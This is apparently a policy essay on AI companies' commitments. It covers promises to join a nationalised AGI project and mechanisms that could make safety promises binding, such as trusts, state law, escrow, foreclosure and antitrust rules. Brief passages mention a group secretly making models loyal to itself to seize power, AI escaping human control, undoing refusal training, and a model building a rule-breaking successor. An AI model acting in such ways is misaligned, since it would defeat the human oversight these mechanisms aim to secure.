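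An international project would answer to several governments. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman had described such a project to OpenAI's employees. He named it after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested an AI equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, the leading companies would merge or pool their research in a consortium that would supply models to the participating countries.

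A minority shareholding is not nationalisation in any of these senses. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes Altman's proposal that leading AI companies each give the United States a 5% stake. The government already owns about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, but CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that it has no seat on Intel's board. A 5% stake would likewise leave the company in charge. It might also make officials less willing to impose rules that cut the company's profits, since the government would share the loss.

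A company that promised only to "join a national project" could therefore argue later that almost any real project was the wrong kind. A more precise promise might be that if Congress passes a law creating an AGI project that includes every American company above a certain size, the company will transfer its model weights, training code and computing contracts within 90 days, and release its research staff from any agreement that stops them from moving. The law would set the price by a published formula, and an independent panel would decide whether the law meets the conditions.

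Each detail removes a way for the company to refuse. Without the reference to Congress, the company could dispute whether a presidential order counted. Without a deadline, it could negotiate for a year while it kept training models. A promise to hand over only the weights would give the project the company's current model but not the people who know how to build the next one. Even if the company kept its promise about staff, it could not guarantee that its researchers would join the project, because they can resign.

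### The clause in OpenAI's Charter

The nearest precedent is a clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The clause does not mention governments, so it could apply to a rival company as well as a national project.

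OpenAI left the details to later agreements, and almost every term gives it room to refuse.

| Term in the Charter | What OpenAI left undefined | How it could refuse to help |
|---|---|---|
| The project is value-aligned and safety-conscious | Whose values count, and how much safety work is enough | Judge the project's safety work inadequate |
| The project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does | How to measure the distance to AGI | Claim that OpenAI is still ahead |
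| The project typically has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" | Who estimates the chance, and what an untypical trigger would be | Estimate the chance at 45% |
| OpenAI stops competing | Whether it must stop selling products, stop training models or both | Stop one research programme and continue the rest |
| OpenAI starts assisting | How many staff, and whether weights and computing power are included | Lend a small team |
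| The parties settle the specifics case by case | Price, control and duration | Fail to reach an agreement |

The meaning of AGI is another difficulty. In the Charter, OpenAI defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* contrasts this with OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman, its president, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought it had arrived. If he is right, the clause can no longer apply, because no other project can now build AGI before OpenAI does.

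The clause would also work badly for a nationalised project. A government that started from nothing would not be close to AGI until the leading companies joined it. OpenAI could truthfully say that the project did not yet meet the condition, and by staying out it could help prevent the project from ever doing so. A promise to join a government project therefore has to take effect when the project begins.

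OpenAI has not made clear whether it still stands by the clause. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, with the clause intact. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published two months earlier, set out five principles to guide the company's work, and none of them included a promise to step aside. Altman wrote that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise, which slightly overstates the change, because Altman did not repeal the Charter. But he promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, and the document does not explain why the clause is missing.

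Collaborating for a period is a much weaker commitment than ceasing to compete. A company could satisfy the new wording by sharing test results with a rival for a month. The old wording is still public, so outsiders cannot tell which version OpenAI would follow. This makes it harder to accuse the company of breaking either.

OpenAI's later statements point away from a single project. The company said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that it wanted many AI companies to succeed under shared safety standards instead of one winner. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* reports that Altman seemed to prefer an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to the CERN model in his talk to employees. An inspectorate would leave OpenAI independent.

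Anthropic has not offered to join a national project either. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) points out that in September Dario Amodei and Altman both asked for a larger government role without mentioning nationalisation. In July, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the Trump administration.

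### Why the promise looks like a strong signal

A company that joined a nationalised AGI project would give up three things that an opportunist values highly. Its directors would no longer decide what to build. Its shareholders would lose the profits from AGI, which could be larger than those from any earlier product. The company would also lose its independence permanently, because it could not easily start again after handing over its staff and weights.

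A committed company would lose the same things but might mind less. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. A company that believed this would regard a safe AGI built by someone else as a success, while an opportunist would see a defeat. The promise should therefore be a greater sacrifice for an opportunist.

Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and would receive 700 for joining a national project. An opportunistic company would lose 300 by joining. A company committed to safety would lose the same 300, but if it values the reduction in risk from a single careful project at 200, its net loss is 100.

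### What the promise would actually cost

Those are the losses on the day the company joins. On the day it makes the promise, joining is only a possibility. Assume that there is a 5% chance that the government ever launches a project. Assume also that in 80% of those cases the government would force the company to join on the same terms, whether or not it had promised. The promise changes what happens only in the remaining 20%, so its expected cost to the opportunist is:

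0.05 × 0.2 × 300 = 3

This is 0.3% of the company's value. The committed company's expected cost is 1. If outsiders' trust is worth 10 to each company, as in the earlier inspections example, both make the promise, and the opportunist gains a net 7. Because both make it, outsiders can't use the promise to identify the committed company, even though it appeared to put the whole company at stake.

The table changes the assumptions to show what makes the promise cheap for the opportunist.

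| Chance of a project | Chance that the state would compel the company anyway | Payment on joining | Expected cost of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 700 | 3 |
| 50% | 80% | 700 | 30 |
| 5% | 0% | 700 | 15 |
| 5% | 80% | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 500 |
| 5% | 80% | 1,100 | −1 |

A low chance of a project weakens the signal most. With the other assumptions unchanged, the chance must exceed one in six for the opportunist to lose more on average by promising than it gains from being trusted. A promise made when nationalisation seems remote therefore reveals little about a company, but repeating it after a serious bill appears in Congress reveals more.

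Compulsion lowers the cost of the promise because the company gives up only what it could otherwise have kept. Generous payment lowers it more directly. In the last row, the company receives more than it is worth, so joining is a profitable sale rather than a sacrifice. If the opportunist thought vague wording would let it refuse nine times out of ten, its expected cost would fall further, from 3 to 0.3.

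Some assumptions in the example may understate the cost of the promise. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and courts usually measure this by market value. If the state forced a company to join, the company might therefore win 1,000 in court. If it had promised to accept 700, it would lose 300 in those cases as well, which would raise the expected cost of the promise from 3 to 15. A promise to accept a fixed discount to market value is therefore a better signal than a promise to accept whatever the government offers.

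The promise might also make a project more likely, since companies that had already agreed would be easier to nationalise. If the promise raised the chance from 5% to 8%, the company would lose 300 in the additional 3% of cases, which adds 9 to the original 3. The total of 12 would exceed the value of trust, so the opportunist would not promise. An influential company's promise is therefore better evidence than a minor company's, for the same reason that its endorsement of an undecided bill is.

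The company's value may also change greatly before the promise comes due. A government is most likely to launch an AGI project when AGI seems close, and the leading company could by then be worth 10,000. If the promise fixed the payment at 700, joining would cost the company 9,300, and the expected cost today would be 93. This would make the promise a strong signal, but only from a company that expected to keep it. An opportunist would plan to break it, and even a sincere company would be tempted to, because joining would cost 31 times the original loss of 300.

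A company that had fallen behind, and was worth only 400 when the project began, would instead gain from a payment of 700. Outsiders should therefore expect weak companies to be keener on nationalisation than leading ones, and treat a promise from the leader as better evidence of commitment.

### Why an opportunist might welcome nationalisation

A company could gain more than money by joining. A project that absorbed every developer would have no domestic competitors, and the managers who ran it might keep much of their power. It could also slow development with little risk of breaking competition law. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports warnings from lawyers that if the leading companies agreed to slow down together, this could count as restricting output under American competition law. Amodei wants an exemption, while OpenAI's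 Chris Lehane thinks the companies don't need one.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, thinks that AI companies want the state to rescue them. In a television interview quoted by Il Foglio, he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun talking about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities, including for copyright, and to protect their finances from competition from freely downloadable models. He predicted that many of Palantir's clients would sue the companies unless nationalisation took place.

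Karp suggested a motive but gave no evidence that either company had acted on it, and Palantir has its own interest in how governments buy AI. His theory also fits poorly with OpenAI's stated preference for many competing companies. But the protection from lawsuits and competitors that he describes would make joining more attractive to an opportunist. In the original example, if that protection were worth 400, the opportunist would join because its loss of 300 would become a gain of 100.

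Legislators could test a company's commitment by asking it to promise to join a project that gave it no immunity for past conduct, capped what its shareholders received and replaced its senior managers. An opportunist hoping for a state-backed monopoly would have little reason to agree, but a committed company would lose little it cared about, unless it believed its own managers were essential to safety.

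### How far the state can already compel companies

The US government showed in 2026 that it could stop a model's use within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

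A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government appeared to be worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited what Fable 5 would do in cybersecurity. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

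The government relaxed the restrictions in stages. Two weeks after the order, it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Wider access began on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June because the government had asked it to, and gave officials the partners' details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". An executive order signed earlier that month had only set up a voluntary scheme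 for companies to show officials new models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. But refusing would have been risky, because the government had just shut down a competitor's best models.

Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but he disliked the government choosing the customers. OpenAI added that this degree of government control should not become permanent. These objections are more informative than OpenAI's compliance because they suggest it would resist at least one form of government direction, although a committed company could also dislike a process with no published standard.

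The Department of Defense had less immediate success with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production, and then labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic went to court, and The Straits Times reported in June that the company was still in a legal and regulatory battle with the government.

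Stopping a company from doing something is easier than making it build something. A government can switch off a model overnight with an export order, but a national project would need legal authority and years of willing work from researchers who could resign. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval. The invented 80% chance of compulsion may therefore be about right for controls on who uses a model but too high for a forced merger. At 40%, the opportunist in the original example would lose 9 instead of 3 by making the promise.

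The current administration also seems unlikely to launch a project. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump spoke warmly in June of making the public partners in the AI companies. When TIME later asked him whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might". He was describing an arrangement like the one with Intel, which leaves managers in control. It is easier to imagine the government giving private companies more direction. InfoCom mentions that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are preparing a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce test new models for safety before release.

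If the government prefers to direct AI companies rather than own them, a company may never have to keep a promise to join a nationalised project. A promise to obey a lawful order to stop training would be less dramatic, but the company would be much more likely to have to keep it.

### Would one project be safer than several?

The public gains from the promise only if the project is better than what it replaces. Davidson and Hadshar compare one Western AGI project with several and conclude that it is very unclear which would be better. They tentatively guess that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

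The best argument for a single project is that merged companies no longer race one another. The racing model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports this. Davidson and Hadshar accept the argument but think the gain could be small, because teams inside one project may still compete and regulation might slow separate companies almost as well. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

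A nationalised project could worsen the race between countries. The United States might increase its lead over China by pooling its companies' computing power, which could let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models. It might even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", so a project launched by his administration might move faster than the companies it absorbed.

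An international project could avoid this problem if China took part. But it would be harder to set up, and governments that spy on one another would have to share the most sensitive technology. A project limited to American allies would not end the race with China.

Security is another common argument for merging. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and attackers might strike earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the government could not help to secure several companies instead, but they admit they are not security experts. If it could not, the case for one project would be much stronger.

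Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would control the most advanced AI and work closely with the government, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. They fear that a small group could secretly make the project's models loyal to itself and use them to seize power. The project could have checks, such as having to publish its risk analyses or let many companies sell access to its models, but once it no longer faced competition, it could abandon these checks more easily than a company can ignore its rivals.

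Outside checks on AI companies are already weak, and merging them into a nationalised project could remove some of these checks. A researcher who left the only AGI project in protest would have no competing developer to join. Officials could also classify the findings of evaluators such as METR. And a legislature may be less willing to investigate a project it sponsors than a private company.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government ownership and central control, and notes that every major technological revolution has produced similar calls. That history is a reason to be cautious about the latest call, but it doesn't show that AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies. Even if leaving AI to a few rich men is dangerous, as Ackerman argues, a president would not necessarily use it better.

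Much of the disagreement depends on which disaster people think is more likely. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and say a much higher estimate could change their conclusion. Someone who expected private companies to lose control of AI might accept a considerable risk of dictatorship to prevent it. Both groups could agree on preparing better rules for either outcome, as Davidson and Hadshar recommend.

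### Conditional and unconditional promises

A company that promises unconditionally to join must hand over its models even if the project is reckless or illegal. If joining a good project would benefit the public by 100 units and joining a bad one would harm it by 150, the promise helps on average only if the chance of a good project is above 60%. No one can estimate that chance with much confidence, because no such project exists yet. A company committed to safety might therefore refuse to promise, so outsiders should not treat a refusal as strong evidence that a company lacks that commitment.

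Adding conditions to the promise solves this problem but gives the company an excuse not to join. If a company promises to join only a "responsible" project and then declines, outsiders may not know whether it is a committed company avoiding a bad project or an opportunist avoiding a good one. OpenAI's Charter has this weakness, because OpenAI judges whether another project is safe enough and benefits from deciding that it isn't.

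The company can reduce the ambiguity by choosing conditions that other people can check, such as whether Congress has passed a law creating the project, whether the law covers all the leading developers, and whether it gives outside evaluators access and the right to publish. Whether the project shares humanity's values is a matter of opinion, so a company that wanted others to believe its promise would leave that condition out or let someone else judge it.

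Even good conditions reduce the promise's expected cost. If half of all possible projects would meet them, the opportunist's expected cost in the original example falls from 3 to 1.5. The company can compensate by accepting a lower payment. Cutting it from 700 to 400 would double the loss on joining and bring the expected cost back to 3. The company would then protect the public from a bad project without lowering the expected cost of its promise.

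A company might also insist that its rivals join. This is reasonable, because a project that left out the leading developer would not end the race. But if every company waits for the others to go first, none will join. A law that takes effect for all of them on the same day avoids this problem, and a company that objects only to acting alone should find it easy to promise to support one.

On balance, a company that believes a single project could be safer has good reason to publish a promise with conditions like these, partly because the conditions would show legislators what an acceptable project looks like. Legislators should give the company little credit for the promise while a project remains unlikely. They would learn more from how the company responded to an actual proposal that met its conditions.

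### Duties to shareholders

Directors who promised to sell a company worth 1,000 for 700 could expect their shareholders to object. Directors of an ordinary American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders. They have wide discretion in business decisions, and might argue that the promise would win goodwill or prevent a worse outcome. But that defence is harder to make when the company would lose more by joining. A larger loss makes the promise a better signal, but it also makes shareholders more likely to challenge it.

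OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A non-profit foundation also controls OpenAI's business. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site critical of the company, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Most of the directors who would have to put the mission above the company's value are therefore also responsible for increasing that value.

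Selling shares to the public would add to the pressure. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* makes this point about OpenAI, which had not gone public by the end of November. Anthropic's shares began trading that month, so it now has many owners who bought in without having heard of such a promise.

The fairest time to make the promise is before investors buy. A company could disclose it in the prospectus, as Anthropic did with its training delay, and anyone who disliked the terms could decline to invest. But outsiders could not learn much about the cost from the share price. At 3 in 1,000, the promise should lower the price by 0.3%, too little to notice among ordinary daily movements.

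Directors may also want the right to withdraw a promise to join an AGI project. In ordinary mergers, a board often reserves the right to withdraw its support if its legal duties require it. A similar clause here would protect directors from lawsuits. But it would be most useful when AGI was close and the company was worth far more than the agreed payment, which is when the government would most want them to keep their promise.

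## What could make a promise about regulation binding?

A promise binds a company if breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it, or if the company cannot break it at all. This depends on who can detect a breach, who can punish it, how large the penalty is compared with the gain, and who can change the terms, since a company that can rewrite a promise whenever it likes does not need to break it.

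In an earlier example, a company promised not to release a model until outside auditors approved it. If an early release would earn the company $2 billion and outsiders would detect the breach half the time, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter it. The table compares six devices that might hold the company to its promise.

| Device | Who can detect a breach | Who can punish it | Size of the penalty | Who can change the terms |
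|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors | Directors and staff | The trust, by replacing directors | No fine | All seven founders together with a shareholder majority |
| OpenAI's foundation, which controls its business | The foundation's safety committee | The foundation and two state attorneys general | No fixed fine, but the committee can halt a release | The foundation's directors, subject to the attorneys general |
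| California's SB 53 | Employees and state officials | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | The company can rewrite its own framework |
| Contract with an agreed forfeit | The other party | A court | The agreed sum, if the court accepts it | The parties to the contract |
| Escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit | An appointed judge | The holder of the deposit | The deposit | Everyone who signed the agreement |
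| Removing the option | Whoever checks that no way around it exists | Nobody needs to | None needed | Ideally nobody acting alone |

### Boards that answer to someone other than shareholders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five members whose power over the board would grow. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, present the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to AI. According to Anthropic, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it.

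NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can now appoint four of the seven directors, and that the founders effectively choose the other three. But the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can only elect and remove its own directors, who could then act against him. If Amodei released a model before the auditors approved it, customers might use it for weeks while the trustees discovered the release, replaced any of their directors who supported him, and waited for the new board to act.

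Anthropic's founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can block it. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warns that founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over a safety delay. Each founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and employees hold an estimated $232 billion. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose more than $1 billion on paper and the employees almost $12 billion.

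AI Lab Watch, a site that monitors AI companies' safety practices, criticised the trust before Anthropic filed to sell shares. At the time, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large a majority of stockholders could change it. AI Lab Watch warned that Amazon and Google might control enough shares to help reach that majority, and that the trustees might avoid decisions stockholders disliked for fear of losing their powers. Anthropic's lawyers had defended the stockholders' power as a failsafe against the trustees' actions.

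Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, answered some of these objections. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that Google and Amazon receive shares without ordinary voting rights. Mowshowitz still concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026.

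Anthropic says in its filing that its plans for the trust's special shares "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* Even if someone else acquired those shares, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. On the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, but he did not say what would happen if it did.

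Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay its Mythos model. He also said the company believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the trust could do if the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees did not.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more direct power over its business. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the business's shares and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI gave them undertakings. On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee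 can halt a release even if it falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These undertakings are harder to abandon than a company policy because the attorneys general can take OpenAI to court. But advance notice gives an official time to object, with no automatic veto, and a future attorney general may care less about AI. The foundation also has limited independence, because most of its directors sit on the business's board. The 2025 terms bar the chair of the safety committee from that board, though he may attend its meetings. Delaware's published summary of the terms mentions no duty to publish the committee's decisions, so outsiders might never learn that it had considered halting a release. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, defended the reorganisation, saying that the non-profit remained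 in control and would have more money for its work.

Both businesses are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to do this, so people whom an unsafe model might harm have no such right unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

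### Laws and contracts

California's SB 53 can turn a company's published promise into a legal duty, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If a framework says that auditors must approve each model before release, releasing a model without that approval breaks the law. Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. California's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

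The law makes violations easier to detect by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. But only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and they are tiny compared with the possible gain. In the example, the expected penalty for one violation would be at most $500,000, or 0.025% of the $2 billion gain. A court would have to find more than 4,000 violations before the penalty deterred the company.

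Penalties based on turnover come closer to outweighing the gain from a violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 at $35 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $1.05 billion, or an expected fine of about $525 million with a 50% chance of detection. Even if detection were certain, the fine would not exceed the gain.

A company may also be able to avoid breaking its framework by changing it. As in New York, the company has 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it, and nobody has to approve the change. The company could delete the promise about auditors, release the model and explain the deletion afterwards. Because it would have to be honest about what it had done, the law is better at making such changes public than at preventing them.

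Consumer-protection law might cover promises outside the framework. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and state attorneys general have similar powers. If a company told customers that auditors approved every model when they did not, officials could call the statement deceptive. They would have a weaker case if the company had meant to keep its promise and openly withdrew it later, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. A vague assurance that safety comes first would be even harder to enforce, because nobody could show when the company broke it.

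The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order on users' privacy. A penalty of that size would have been enough to deter the early release in the example. But Facebook was already under an order, unlike an AI company that has only published a promise.

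A contract can set a larger penalty from the start. For example, the company could agree with a non-profit to forfeit $5 billion if it releases a model without the auditors' approval. But American courts often refuse to enforce an agreed sum far larger than the other party's expected loss, and a non-profit might lose nothing from an unapproved release. The non-profit could instead ask a court to block the release, but that would help only if it found out beforehand.

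The other party must also want to enforce the contract. A customer who was promised audited models might prefer to get a new one sooner without the audit, and a non-profit that relied on the company's donations might agree to drop the claim. The best partner would be an organisation with independent funding, a duty to enforce the promise and no stake in the release.

### Money held by someone else

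Escrow is a form of reducible cost. The company gets its deposit back only if it keeps its promise, so nobody has to collect a penalty. In the example, a $5 billion deposit would be enough, because the expected loss from an early release would be $2.5 billion.

A leading AI company could afford such a deposit. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures in Mowshowitz. If the deposit earned 4% a year in government bonds and the company could have earned 8% by investing the money in its business, keeping the promise would cost $200 million a year. An opportunist planning to release a model early would also expect to lose $2.5 billion. Outsiders can therefore learn something from the deposit about whether the company intends to keep its promise, and the deposit also gives the company a reason to wait.

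Someone must decide whether the company has broken its promise. A bank that holds the money can check whether the auditors signed an approval before the release date, but it cannot judge whether a model was "safe enough". The parties could send disputes to a panel of arbitrators not chosen solely by the company or by the recipient of a forfeited deposit. The recipient should not decide, because it would gain from finding a breach. The money should not go to the auditors, because they could then earn billions by withholding approval.

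One of three difficulties that Patell and Guest identify with escrow between states is deciding when to return the deposit. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, the depositing state can break its promise the next day. An AI company could leave its deposit in place until a law imposed the same duty on it. Patell and Guest also suggest keeping computer chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them if the owner broke its promise. The owner could still use the chips remotely, which would make an indefinite deposit less expensive.

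The deposit might also need to be very large. If AI became so profitable that an early release was worth $100 billion, the company would need to deposit more than $200 billion, which exceeds all of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. Patell and Guest propose increasing the deposit as the sender's economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. A company might deposit its own shares, whose value would rise with the company's. But the gain from breaking a promise could still grow faster than the share price, especially if the company expected one model to give it a permanent lead.

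The third difficulty is that a state with very powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. A company is more likely to go to court, where it could delay payment for years or argue that the forfeit was an unlawful penalty.

### Removing the option

A company could try to make breaking its promise impossible instead of expensive. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. If it worked perfectly, the company could not break its promise, however strong the temptation.

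For example, a company might encrypt its model weights so that running the model for customers required two digital keys, one held by the auditors. Or it could keep the model in data centres whose owner would refuse to run it for customers until the auditors signed off. Either arrangement would fail if the company had another copy of the weights, could persuade whoever else controlled access to cooperate, or could train a similar model elsewhere.

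Patell and Guest consider building the limits into the AI or its hardware. Developers cannot yet reliably make a capable model refuse every request of a certain kind, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse. Chips that enforce rules on what people run on them might take several years to develop. A model that follows the rules could also help build a successor that doesn't follow them.

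If a company removes an option, no one has to set a penalty, but the company therefore has to prove that there is no way around the restriction. This approach may work best for a narrow promise, such as keeping one finished model from customers for 90 days. A promise never to build a dangerous system would require control over everything the company might train later.

### "We will if the others do"

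In the earlier example of a common rule, a company that obeyed while its rivals raced earned 0. A company that promises unconditionally to obey risks that outcome. If it promises to obey only once all its rivals have made the same promise, it earns 2 when they refuse, the same as if it had promised nothing. When they all agree, each earns 6, provided that the expected penalty for cheating is more than the 4 a company would gain by cheating.

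The companies could avoid waiting for one another by signing a contract that takes effect when the last named company signs. The contract would also have to specify what counts as obeying and who checks. A statement that a company will be careful "if others are" specifies neither, so the company can always claim that someone else is being careless.

A promise that binds a company only if all its rivals agree is a weak signal when agreement seems unlikely, because an opportunist that expects one rival to refuse can sign without giving anything up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it will admit embedded evaluators on its own but take the other steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry does. A committed company might reasonably take that position, but so might an opportunist that expected Meta or xAI to refuse. Anthropic would send a more informative signal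 by publishing a contract that its rivals could sign.

Competition law limits such contracts. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually rule agreements to restrict output illegal without considering their benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

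Felstead applies these rules to coordinated pausing, a scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. Work resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. The table shows how the legal risk depends on who arranges the pause.

| Version | How companies come to pause | Antitrust risk |
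|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to arrange tests, notify one another and pause | Considerable, because they agree to restrict output |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause | Some, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence |
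| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders them to pause | None |

A voluntary pause carries the least antitrust risk when companies make no agreement with each other, but they can abandon it at any time. Only a legal requirement would both bind them and avoid the antitrust risk, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby for one together.

OpenAI's old promise to help a rival that was close to building AGI raises the same issue. Felstead argues that OpenAI could probably decide on its own to stop competing, but would presumably need the rival's consent to help it. A court might treat the resulting arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

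Felstead wants Congress or regulators to protect genuine safety cooperation from antitrust law. Guidance from federal officials would reduce the legal uncertainty, but it might not be enough, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases. A law that exempted specific safety agreements would give companies more protection, but it would need limits so that companies couldn't use "safety" as an excuse to keep prices high.

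### A model of voluntary commitments

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) compare punishing every unsafe developer with punishing only those that had promised to be safe. In their model, two developers race for a prize of 10,000 over an average of 100 rounds. In each round, they also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays 1 per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but may suffer a disaster that destroys all its gains.

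Suppose the chance of disaster is 60%. Two safe developers each receive 50 per round from the prize and 2 from the market, minus the cost of 1, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer racing a safe one would earn about 152 per round without a disaster, but the risk of disaster reduces its average to about 61. The table gives a developer's average earnings per round in all four cases.

| | The other developer is safe | The other developer is unsafe |
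|---|---|---|
| The developer is safe | 51 | 1 |
| The developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both were safe. But if the chance of disaster is 20%, two unsafe developers earn 62 each, more than two safe ones. With these speeds, both developers in the model are better off being unsafe when the risk is below about 33%. Between 33% and 78%, both would be better off being safe, but they tend to be unsafe. Above 78%, they tend to be safe even without punishment.

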